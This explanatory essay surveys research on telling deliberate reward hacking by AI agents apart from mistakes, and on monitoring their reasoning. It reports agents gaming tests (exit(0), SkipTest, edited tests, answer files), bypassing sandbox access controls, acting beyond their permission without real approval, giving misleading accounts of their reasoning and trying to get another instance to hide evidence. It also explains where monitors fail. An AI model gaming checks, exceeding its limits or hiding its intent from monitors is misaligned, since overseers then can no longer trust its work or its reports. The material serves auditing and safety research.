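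Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, argue that actions and logs can show on their own that an agent used an exploit. They avoid most disputes about what counts as an exploit by planting the exploits themselves. Agents play text games, such as the word-guessing game Wordle, and have access to a mock file system. The software that handles every action raises a flag when the agent uses a planted weakness, so no judge has to interpret the transcript. Each hack is defined as a function h(obs, a), which equals 1 if the action a triggers the hack after the observation obs, and 0 otherwise.

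The experiment covered 12 models and 21 games, with five sequences of three games for each model and set-up. The hack rate, the share of sequences with at least one flag, averaged 17.2%. It ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and varied a lot between weaknesses.

| Planted weakness | What raises the flag | Average hack rate | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% | Opening files out of curiosity |
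| Bug in the game's code | Exploiting the bug, such as placing a larger disk on a smaller one in Tower of Hanoi | 34.8% | Making an illegal move by mistake |
| Exposed instructions | Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | Browsing the folder of past games that the prompt mentions |
| Editable messages | Adding text that the opponent will read | 3.8% | Mistaking the file for the agent's own notes |

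Roth and colleagues mention two of the innocent causes, curiosity and accidental use of a bug. The other two are guesses based on the files' names and locations. The flag is equally certain in every row, but what it implies about the agent's purpose is more certain in some rows than in others.

In the repetition experiment, three models each played 20 runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, with the answer in a hidden file. The models remembered their earlier games. They often needed several games to find the file, but once a model had read it, it almost always read it again. Roth and colleagues conclude that this pattern is hard to explain by chance and points to deliberate exploitation. They contrast it with a child who knows the rules of Tower of Hanoi but occasionally puts a larger disk on a smaller one.

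Chance is an unlikely explanation, but it covers only independent slips. A misunderstanding can also cause repeated errors, as when a child who has misunderstood the rule misplaces the disks in every game.

Their set-up also makes a lasting false belief about permission quite likely. The prompt told the models that they had access to the user's file system, listed the tools for using it and said that file operations would not use up a turn. It did not forbid reading any of the files. Roth and colleagues left what was allowed unclear on purpose, because instructions for real work are often unclear too. A model that took the prompt as permission in one game would remember both the permission and the file's location in the next, so the later reads add little evidence to the first.

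One of their examples fits this explanation well. Gemini 3.1 Pro found a bug in Wordle and decided not to use it because that would break the rules, but it kept looking for where the game stored the secret word. It may have thought the rules covered its guesses but not the files. In other examples, models openly described their actions as cheating, so a false belief can't explain every case.

Starting each run without memory of the others would remove only part of the problem. o3 hacked every run of one RE-Bench task, but the model and instructions were the same each time, so a single misreading of those instructions could have produced every hack. A rate of 100% is good evidence that the model will hack the task again, but much weaker evidence of why.

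Hacking after a clear ban is more informative. In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues told models to play fair and avoid hacks and unintended behaviour. The models hacked less often but did not stop. A model that still reads the answer from a file is unlikely to believe that every method is allowed, though it might not consider opening the file a hack.

### Actions that a mistaken agent would rarely take

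In the invented example, a mistaken agent edited the test 10% of the time. If the log instead showed an action that a mistaken agent would take only 1% of the time, there would be 80 deliberate cases and 9 mistaken ones. That single action would make deliberate gaming about 90% likely, slightly more likely than two ordinary edits would if the mistakes were independent. An auditor therefore learns more from one action that is hard to explain innocently than from many repeats of an ambiguous one.

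Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a program that generates walking, jumping and running movements for a simulated two-legged robot. Its program included a function that rewrote the file describing the robot so that the robot's parts weighed almost nothing, which would let almost any movement pass the physics check. The agent later revised this function so that it could find the file when the scorer ran the program. An agent that had included the function by mistake would have had no reason to make that repair. The edits are strong evidence that the agent wanted to influence the check, and it is hard to imagine a reading of the task that would allow this.

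Even an elaborate series of actions may not reveal the agent's aim. In another of their cases, a task based on the game Civilization VI, the agent tried to open a locked folder of reference material and was denied access. It then searched the sandbox and found a control program that accepted commands without a password. After testing this route with a harmless file, it used the program to place an answer in a folder where it had no permission to write.

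The order of these steps rules out an accident. But the intended solution also puts its answer in that folder, so an agent that only wanted to deliver its own work would have had a reason to write there too. The earlier attempt to access the locked folder makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The scorer rejected the file and the run scored zero, so Bhandari and colleagues would not have counted the run, but Zheng and colleagues recorded it as a violation.

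## What does the model's written reasoning add?

In the Civilization VI run, the log doesn't show whether the agent wanted to get around the scorer or only to deliver its own answer. What the model wrote just before using the control program might settle this.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reasoning can also reveal attempts an auditor would never notice from a log. An agent might plan to return the expected answer to a known test, find that this fails, and then fix the bug properly. Its final files would look fine, but the plan would still show that it had been willing to cheat.

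### OpenAI's comparison of two monitors

A monitor is a model or program that reads transcripts and flags suspected misconduct. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues measured how much better a monitor performs when it can read the agent's reasoning (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). The agent was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, which was still in training and belonged to the same family as o1 and o3-mini. In each training environment, its task was to add functionality to a code repository so that all the unit tests passed.

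The two hacks that spread through nearly all of these environments were simple. In one, the agent called exit(0), which ends a program and reports no error. Because of a bug in the environment, this ended the run before all the tests had finished, and the attempt still passed. In the other, the agent's code raised SkipTest, a signal that makes Python's testing software skip a test.

Both monitors were GPT-4o with the same prompt, which asked whether a "student" had tried to hack the tests. One received only the tool calls and final outputs, while the other also received the reasoning. To count the hacks each monitor missed, Baker and colleagues searched all the training runs for the text patterns the two hacks leave in code. They also tried a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, as a monitor. The table gives each monitor's recall, which is the share of actual hacks it flagged.

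| Monitor | What it read | exit(0) | SkipTest | Both hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Actions, outputs and reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% |

The reasoning helped most with exit(0), perhaps because legitimate programs also call it, so the command alone does not look suspicious. It helped the weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, very little, although that model often failed to return a verdict. False alarms are harder to measure because some flags that matched neither of the two hacks pointed to genuine hacks of other kinds. About 81% of the actions-only monitor's flags matched one of the two, compared with 77% when reasoning was added.

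Baker and colleagues show two of the hacks that GPT-4o missed even when it could read the agent's reasoning. Both times it noticed the behaviour but excused it. In one case, the agent had also written some working code, and GPT-4o judged the whole solution correct. In the other, it assumed that the skipped tests covered only optional features. A stricter prompt might correct such errors.

The 95% figure applies to two crude hacks that are easy to find in the code afterwards. The monitor also caught more elaborate hacks, such as an agent decompiling a leftover copy of the reference solution, but nobody knows how many of those it missed. It was less effective against simple hacks that exploit superficial patterns, such as special formatting that fools a scoring model. The models are also old, and newer agents may reason less openly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*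 (2026) found that monitors often missed hacking by models trained on a faulty reward, especially on coding tasks where the reasoning had shrunk to short, uninformative phrases.

A flag from such a monitor doesn't establish intent. GPT-4o's prompt said that hacking is never acceptable, even when the task lacks information, so GPT-4o should also flag an agent that edited a test because it believed the test was wrong. An auditor has to read what the agent wrote to judge its motive.

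### What different statements support

A model's remark that a loophole exists is weak evidence of intent to exploit it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, quotes a model that wrote "the checker verifies that report.json contains precision, recall, and f1 as floats". A careful programmer might make the same note before doing the task honestly, so the remark shows only that the model knew the checker looked for three numbers in a file.

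A statement that the route is improper is much stronger evidence, because it counts against the explanation that the agent thought the route was allowed. Before using exit(0), OpenAI's agent wrote "This is unnatural but tests might pass". It named no rule, but it distinguished its plan from a normal solution. Roth and colleagues found that models in their text games sometimes acknowledged the rules in their reasoning and then broke them. Restating a ban is stronger evidence when it comes immediately before the violation, because a model that copied out the ban fifty steps earlier might have lost track of it.

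An agent can notice a problem in its written reasoning without admitting that it is breaking the rules. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on tasks whose tests contradicted the specification. Two judges agreed that the agent had recognised the contradiction in 454 of them (97%), and the paper concludes that nearly every cheating agent knew what it was doing. But an agent can see the contradiction and decide in good faith that the test takes priority. In 161 episodes (34%), the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. That count is a safer basis for saying that agents knew the evaluator would object, though it may still be too high because "hardcoding" can be a neutral description.

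A plan in the model's reasoning connects an action to its purpose. In OpenAI's example of the skipped unit tests, the model wrote "This should skip all tests" just before it added the code. An auditor can check a plan like this against the next tool call. The actions described in the plan matter more than the model's label for them. OpenAI's models often wrote "Let's hack", but programmers also use "hack" for any quick workaround. In one run the context makes the meaning clear, because the agent had repeatedly failed to write a correct solution and then returned the error codes that the tests expected.

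An agent that weighed an honest alternative is less likely to have acted by reflex. One model in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* wrote of its exploit, "This is simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm." Formal definitions of intent require an alternative to compare the action with, and the model named one itself. Compared with that alternative, it intended to save effort as well as to pass. But nothing in the sentence suggests that the model thought the shortcut was forbidden. Agents in the study's other examples also describe their exploits as ordinary ways to be efficient. These examples support a finding that the agent took a shortcut deliberately, but not that it knowingly cheated.

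The most serious finding in a model's reasoning is a plan to hide something, but auditors can mistake innocent remarks for one. In 163 of the 467 cheating episodes (35%), the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. One of these agents, Qwen3.7-Plus, had edited a test that expected three words in "hello world". It wrote that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary". The experimenters had mentioned an auditor, and the model expected the auditor to approve. A plan to leave the edit out of the final report, followed by a report without it, would be much better evidence of concealment, as would an instruction to someone else to keep quiet. METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentions incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

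A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a guess that the situation is artificial. OpenAI's 2025 agent occasionally suggested that a task looked odd because it was "In training". Such a guess can support an innocent explanation for exploiting the environment, since METR thinks models might treat its tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

Often there is no relevant statement at all. Among models that expose their reasoning, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploit episodes and none in the other 28%. What silence implies depends on how often guilty agents admit what they are doing. In the earlier invented example, 80 agents edited a test deliberately and 90 by mistake, so the probability that an edit was deliberate was 47%. Suppose that 60 of the 80 first wrote that the edit broke a rule, and so did 6 of the 90, who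 then lost track of the rule. The probabilities are now

60 / (60 + 6) ≈ 91% with such a statement, and 20 / (20 + 84) ≈ 19% without one.

Here, the absence of such a statement makes it less likely that the agent acted deliberately. But if only 10 of the 80 deliberate agents had written one, the probability that an agent without a statement acted deliberately would be 70 / (70 + 84), or about 45%, almost the same as before anyone read the reasoning.

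### What agents wrote about planted shortcuts

*BAITBENCH*, the August 2026 study in which agents build models to predict a value from a table, allows a larger count of such statements. Its shortcuts are optional in two of the three tasks, because an agent can also make useful predictions honestly. In the task with overlapping sources, the value to predict for a row is

y = βᵀx + b + noise,

where x holds the row's 50 features, β is a fixed set of weights that an honest model can learn, and b is an offset for the source that the features do not reveal. Each source supplies four training rows and one public test row. The learnable part accounts for about 40% of the variation in y, the offset for another 40% and noise for the rest.

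A model that doesn't exploit the source's offset therefore leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. A model that averages the source's four training values also captures the offset, and leaves only about 25% unexplained on the public test. The hidden test uses new sources, whose offsets can't be estimated from the training data. In another task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same value, so a model can copy that value. The remaining task is the one with coin-flip labels.

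Prasad and colleagues collected 1,258 runs from seven agents. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, separately examined each run's file access, calls to the scorer, submitted code, final write-up, and scores on the public and hidden tests. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs. On 25 difficult cases with a clear human verdict, each judge matched it 19 times. Both judges labelled 681 runs as reward hacking, and a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, then sorted those runs by what the agent had written.

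| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share of 681 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% | The agent knew where the good score came from |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% | The agent had doubts and submitted anyway |
| Mentioned only overfitting or generalisation | 225 | 33.0% | Little about this shortcut |
| Showed no awareness | 46 | 6.8% | Little either way |
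| Left no usable prose | 6 | 0.9% | Nothing |

The top two rows add up to 404 runs (59.3%) in which the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method. Prasad and colleagues also give a broader figure of 629 runs (92.4%) with at least some awareness, which includes the 225 runs in the middle row. But a general worry about overfitting (fitting the known data too closely to predict new data well) is routine in this kind of work and doesn't show that the agent had spotted the planted shortcut.

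Even the 291 runs are not clear admissions, because the ordinary instructions banned direct use of the test labels and asked for the best score but did not ban looking up a source's training values. An agent could consider that good modelling and report it as such. The 113 runs are better evidence that agents knew something was wrong. They are unevenly spread across models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioning the method in 34.7% of its hacking runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.1%. The two models may differ in what they recognise or only in what they write down.

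Prasad and colleagues call the text they analysed "agent-authored prose" and do not identify it as raw reasoning. The counts therefore measure what agents acknowledged in prose, and the agents may have worked out more than they wrote. The sorting was also imperfect, since 28 of Gemini's 675 outputs contained at least one internal inconsistency.

In half of the runs, the prompt told agents not to rely on leaks, duplicates or overlapping sources, to discard any result that seemed to depend on them, and to report the problem in the write-up. With this prompt, the average rate of reward hacking fell from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, but four of the seven agents showed no significant change. In a smaller follow-up, agents also had to label each experiment valid or invalid, and this did not consistently reduce reward hacking either.

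The validity prompt did change what agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 matched pairs of runs in which the agent hacked under both prompts. With the validity prompt, the share that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share that questioned the method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. Part of this increase probably comes from the prompt's request to report such problems, so it doesn't show that more agents noticed them. But questioning the method is stronger evidence of intent under this prompt, because the agent then submitted the solution after being told not to. This happened in about 63 of the runs.

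### Raw reasoning and summaries

Raw reasoning is the exact text a model generates before its answer or next action. Outsiders often see a summary instead, usually written by another model. *Beyond Training* (2026) checked providers' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI returned summaries and a count of the hidden tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Anthropic had options to return the reasoning in full, summarise it or omit it, and omitted it by default for some models.

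Developers have reasons to show users summaries instead of a model's raw reasoning. The raw reasoning may contain material that breaks their usage policies, and training the model to keep it presentable could teach the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that developers skip this training and show users a cleaned-up version instead. Baker and colleagues add that summaries make it harder for others to copy a model by training on its reasoning.

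A summary of the model's reasoning loses details that an auditor needs to distinguish one finding from another. It may turn "this breaks the rule" into "considered a workaround", or leave out an honest alternative that the model rejected. It may also merge several steps, so that the auditor can't tell whether the model mentioned a ban before or after making the banned edit. The word "bypass" in a summary may be the summariser's rather than the model's.

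Omissions also make the absence of a rule-breaking statement weaker evidence against deliberate gaming. Suppose that a summary drops half of these statements in the invented example, leaving 30 from deliberate agents and 3 from mistaken ones. A statement that remains still makes deliberate gaming 91% likely. If the summary contains no such statement, the probability is 50 / (50 + 87), or about 36%, compared with 19% for the raw text.

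Unequal access to models' reasoning makes the models hard to compare. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had the full reasoning of the Anthropic models they tested but not of GPT-5. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the providers supplied summaries of GPT-5.6's and Gemini's reasoning rather than the full text. If the summaries for one of these models seem to contain fewer admissions than those for another, the summariser may be part of the reason.

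METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that access to GPT-5's raw reasoning raised monitors' catch rates by over 50 percentage points. Summarised reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped much less, possibly because monitors already caught that model very often without it. An auditor with neither raw reasoning nor a summary has only the visible answer, which can leave out even more than a summary does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, by giving them misleading hints. When the hidden reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the visible answer omitted it 55.4% of the time. The answer alone acknowledged the influence in 0.5% of cases.

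Written reasoning adds less when a model openly describes its methods in its visible output. In a 2025 pilot, METR wrote a classifier to detect reward hacking in reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random others with METR. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about reward hacking, and in every case it read, the reasoning closely resembled what o3 had described in its visible output. The raw reasoning was terse and often not in full sentences, but people could follow it.

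This arrangement lets an outsider check some reasoning without receiving all of it. But 10 random cases are weak evidence about what the classifier missed. If 5% of the unflagged queries had contained reward hacking, the chance of finding none in a random 10 would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

OpenAI gave METR direct access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. Identifying cheating correctly mattered because it greatly affected METR's estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. METR does not report how many of the cheating attempts it could have recognised from the model's actions alone.

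The conditions of access also required OpenAI to approve the published post and gave it the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. Still, under such terms an auditor may be convinced by a passage of raw reasoning that nobody else can check.

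## How far can the written reasoning be believed?

An explicit plan to cheat is strong evidence that an agent cheated on purpose. Reasoning without such a plan is only weak evidence that it didn't, because agents often cheat without writing it down.

In the invented example of 80 deliberate and 90 mistaken edits, an edit had a 47% chance of being deliberate before anyone read the reasoning. The table shows how that chance changes depending on how often each group of agents writes a statement of intent, or something that looks like one.

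| Deliberate agents that state their intent | Mistaken agents that seem to | Probability of a deliberate edit, with a statement | Probability without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| 25% | 10% | 69% | 43% |
| 95% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| 95% | 10% | 89% | 5% |

A statement of intent in an agent's written reasoning is convincing if agents that exploit a test by mistake hardly ever write anything that reads like one. When the reasoning contains no such statement, that is reassuring only if nearly all agents that exploit the test deliberately would have written one.

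Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the model's behaviour. Monitorability is how well someone reading the reasoning can detect a particular kind of behaviour. Reasoning can be monitorable without being fully faithful, because it may leave out much of what shaped an action and still mention the one thing an auditor needs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls reading the reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour promising but imperfect, and warns that developers could lose this ability by how they build their models.

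### Plans that agents don't carry out

An agent may write down a plan to cheat and then do something else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of impossible coding tasks. A monitor that read only the reasoning sometimes flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking in runs where the grader found none. The reasoning in those runs looked suspicious because it contained tuning on test data, timing tricks, and temporary hacks that the model later removed.

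If the agent removed the hack before submitting, its score can stand, even though it had been willing to cheat. An auditor therefore has to compare the plan with the final files before concluding that the agent exploited the scorer. A model's final output can also contradict the reasoning before it, as the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes.

Agents can also act against the good intentions in their written reasoning. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to lead to this behaviour, Astra considered the limits of the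 task in its reasoning every time, but still often exceeded them.

The drop from 12% to 0.4% suggests that unclear instructions played a part in most of the violations. Astra may have misread what it was allowed to do or used the ambiguity as an excuse. What it did after asking for permission is more revealing. It often asked the user before taking certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its raw reasoning shows it had recognised the messages as automated, so it can't have believed a person had approved.

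### Anthropic's hint experiments

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint. Researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint, and if its answer changes to the hinted one, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In one example, from the LessWrong forum post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, the prompt says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is (A). Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so researchers also check how often they switch to unhinted options.

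Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, reports on a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in an average of 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts disclosure in the same study at "well under 20%", which fits those averages only if it refers to particular hints.

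The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, which is closer to exploiting a scorer. According to Exame, the models often invented a false justification for the wrong answer instead of mentioning the hint, even though nobody had trained them against a monitor. *One Faithful Pass* also reports that training on outcomes made the reasoning more faithful at first, but that the improvement soon levelled off.

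The same thing can happen in a coding task. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses the term "silent reward hacking" for cases where a model is given faulty code and some visible tests, then submits a table of the tests' expected answers while its reasoning describes a genuine analysis of the bug. An auditor who read only the reasoning would think the model had tried to repair the code, but the submitted table shows that it hadn't.

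If agents admitted to cheating as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, the top rows of the table above would apply, and reasoning that didn't mention cheating would hardly count in an agent's favour. But the two rates may not be similar. Using a professor's opinion isn't necessarily cheating, and a model may leave it out as unimportant. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness.

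Newer models are harder to test this way. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. If a model ignores the hint, researchers can't learn whether it would have disclosed using it. According to the title of the LessWrong post, such tests still mostly work, so this problem may be less serious than Anthropic's reports suggest.

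### METR's reply

A model can copy an answer from a hint without reasoning. METR made this the central point of its reply, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025). It argued that a monitor needs only enough information to detect the target behaviour, not a complete account of what influenced the model. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad, which a model uses to plan or to keep track of intermediate results. If the model can't do a task without the scratchpad, the important steps should appear there.

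METR tested how far written reasoning can be believed by giving models questions they couldn't answer unaided, along with clues to the answers. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the clue.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, found something similar in training. They gave models maths problems with the answer in the prompt as a hint, and made the hint harder to use by replacing, for example, 12 with 3×3+3. Models took longer to learn to exploit the harder hints, though all eventually did. A large monitor could catch models that had to work out the hint, because they had to write the calculation down, but it often missed those that copied the answer directly.

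For sandbox exploits, this means that an agent's silence is stronger evidence against intent when the exploit takes more planning. An agent can change the expected result in a test file with a single edit, so it may not need to write anything about it. Getting past several access controls takes planning, and it would be surprising if none of that planning appeared in the reasoning. If the transcript is complete, its absence may suggest that the agent had no such plan. But this argument depends on what a particular model can do without writing, which has changed a lot since 2025.

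### TRACE

Wang and colleagues developed a method called TRACE for the simple hacks that a monitor is likely to miss. It assumes that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the task. A model that is cheating may write a long and convincing explanation, but it should be able to give the passing answer long before that explanation is finished. TRACE works as follows:

1. Take a response that passed, with its full reasoning.
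2. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
3. At each point, make the model stop reasoning and answer at once. In the maths tests, the researchers sampled five answers each time.
4. Work out the average reward at each point, counting an answer as a pass if the scorer would accept it.
5. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning that remains, and measure the area under the curve.
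6. Flag the response if the area is larger than the average for the same model before it was trained on the task.

If R(t) is the average reward after the model has seen a fraction t of its reasoning, the score is

TRACE = ∫₀¹ R(t) dt.

The following table uses invented pass rates, joined by straight lines to calculate the area.

| Response | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
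| Honest work on a hard problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Copying a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Honest work on an easy problem | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.50, TRACE would correctly flag the leaked answer, but it would also flag the honest answer to the easy problem.

To test the method, the researchers trained models from the Qwen2.5 family on tasks with planted loopholes. In one set of maths problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the scorer accepted any negative number. The coding tasks either included a solution in the prompt, with an instruction not to cheat, or gave full marks to any program containing the word "else". To find out which responses relied on a loophole, they replaced the hint with a wrong one or scored the response again without the loophole.

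Researchers compared TRACE with a monitor that read the reasoning, using the F1 score, which combines the share of actual hacks that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. In one comparison using prompts that leaked the answer, TRACE scored close to 1.0 on maths, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also did better when only part of the training data contained a loophole.

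In one example, the question was how many irregular triangles can be formed from the corners of a cube. In its reasoning, the model reached a wrong intermediate result, then appeared to correct itself and arrived at the hinted answer. But when the researchers cut the reasoning short, the model could already give that answer, so the apparent correction was a way of reaching an answer it already had.

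TRACE has several blind spots:

- A model may solve a task without needing its reasoning, or guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. It then passes early without exploiting a planted loophole.
- A model that has learned to reason for too long will also score higher, even on honest answers.
- If the model was already hacking before training, the threshold will be too high and TRACE will miss later hacks.
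- If the model writes no reasoning, there is nothing to cut short. One of the smaller Qwen models learned to skip its reasoning entirely.
- Wang and colleagues expect that training a model to get lower TRACE scores would teach it to hack in ways that TRACE can't detect.

The loopholes were also simpler than many real ones, and the tests used single answers instead of agents acting over many steps. Even a correct flag shows only that the answer was available early. The model could have thought the ID number was a legitimate clue. TRACE can therefore help show that a model took a shortcut, but not that it knew the shortcut was forbidden.

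### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI set out to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from December 2025. The main score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of runs without it that the monitor clears. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that catches 90% of hacks and clears 80% of honest runs scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest runs. A monitor that flags runs by coin toss scores about 0.25.

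Some of the tests change one thing in the model's environment, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others check whether the monitor can identify which steps the model took to solve a problem with only a few possible solutions. The rest check whether it can identify a property of the result, such as whether the model hacked the reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, which fits the company's earlier comparison of monitors. Longer reasoning generally makes a model easier to monitor. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues publicly released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

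By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol" and that its reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information. The system card attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter reasoning, which is sometimes empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closes when the two models' reasoning is equally long.

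In other tests, the wording of the reasoning can make an exploit harder to spot. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to say that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as necessarily deliberate concealment, but the wording makes the reasoning less useful for judging intent. An auditor looking for admissions might miss behaviour in Astra that they would catch in GPT-5.6 Sol.

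Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, although OpenAI thinks part of the gain came from monitors misjudging GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion had influenced Astra's answer, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that opinion. Its final answers, however, cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed this. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, though monitors that could also see its actions generally did much better.

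A monitor can miss more violations when it sees a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Exame reports a test in which AISI used a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to monitor GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security task. With only the record of actions, the monitor missed 19% of the transcripts that contained violations. When it also received the full reasoning, it missed 51%.

This is the reverse of OpenAI's 2025 result, where GPT-4o caught far more hacks after reading the reasoning. A plausible explanation is that GPT-6 Astra's account of its actions persuaded the monitor that they were acceptable. AISI also points out that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI hasn't reported how many transcripts the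 comparison included or why the monitor did worse, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tests. It still seems sensible for an auditor to judge the agent's actions before reading its explanation.

Astra's reasoning may also be harder to follow than that of earlier models. AISI could generally understand it, but it was more compressed and contained more unclear phrases. The summaries weren't a dependable substitute, because up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated hacking runs.

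### Does Astra reason outside its text?

In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra partly with a method called a looped transformer, or recurrent depth. An ordinary language model passes its input through each layer once for every piece of text it produces, while a looped transformer passes it through some of the layers several times. This can save computing power, but the model may also work out more of its answer internally, where nobody can read it.

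Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm. They said that OpenAI had limited its use of the method to keep the model's reasoning legible. This partially confirms the report, because they disputed the method's consequences but not its use. Pachocki also promised to share more about the architecture later.

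Independent writers remained cautious about Astra's architecture. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred to "architecture rumors" on 9 September. In December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer. It therefore remains uncertain how much of Astra's reasoning the method moves out of the text.

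There is better evidence that Astra can do more without written reasoning, whatever the cause. AISI gave models competition maths problems to answer without writing any reasoning, then estimated how long a person would need for problems that each model solves half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training.

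OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) explains more generally that models get better at reasoning without writing it down when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

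An auditor can therefore infer less from METR's result. Written reasoning is still likely to reveal an exploit that the model couldn't carry out without it, but fewer exploits will require written reasoning. TRACE has a related problem, because a model that can solve harder tasks without written reasoning will pass early more often even when it solves them honestly.

### How training changes what a model writes

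Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can remove the stated intent without stopping the behaviour. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the developer penalised the model for suspicious reasoning, because if so, clean reasoning is very weak evidence of innocence.

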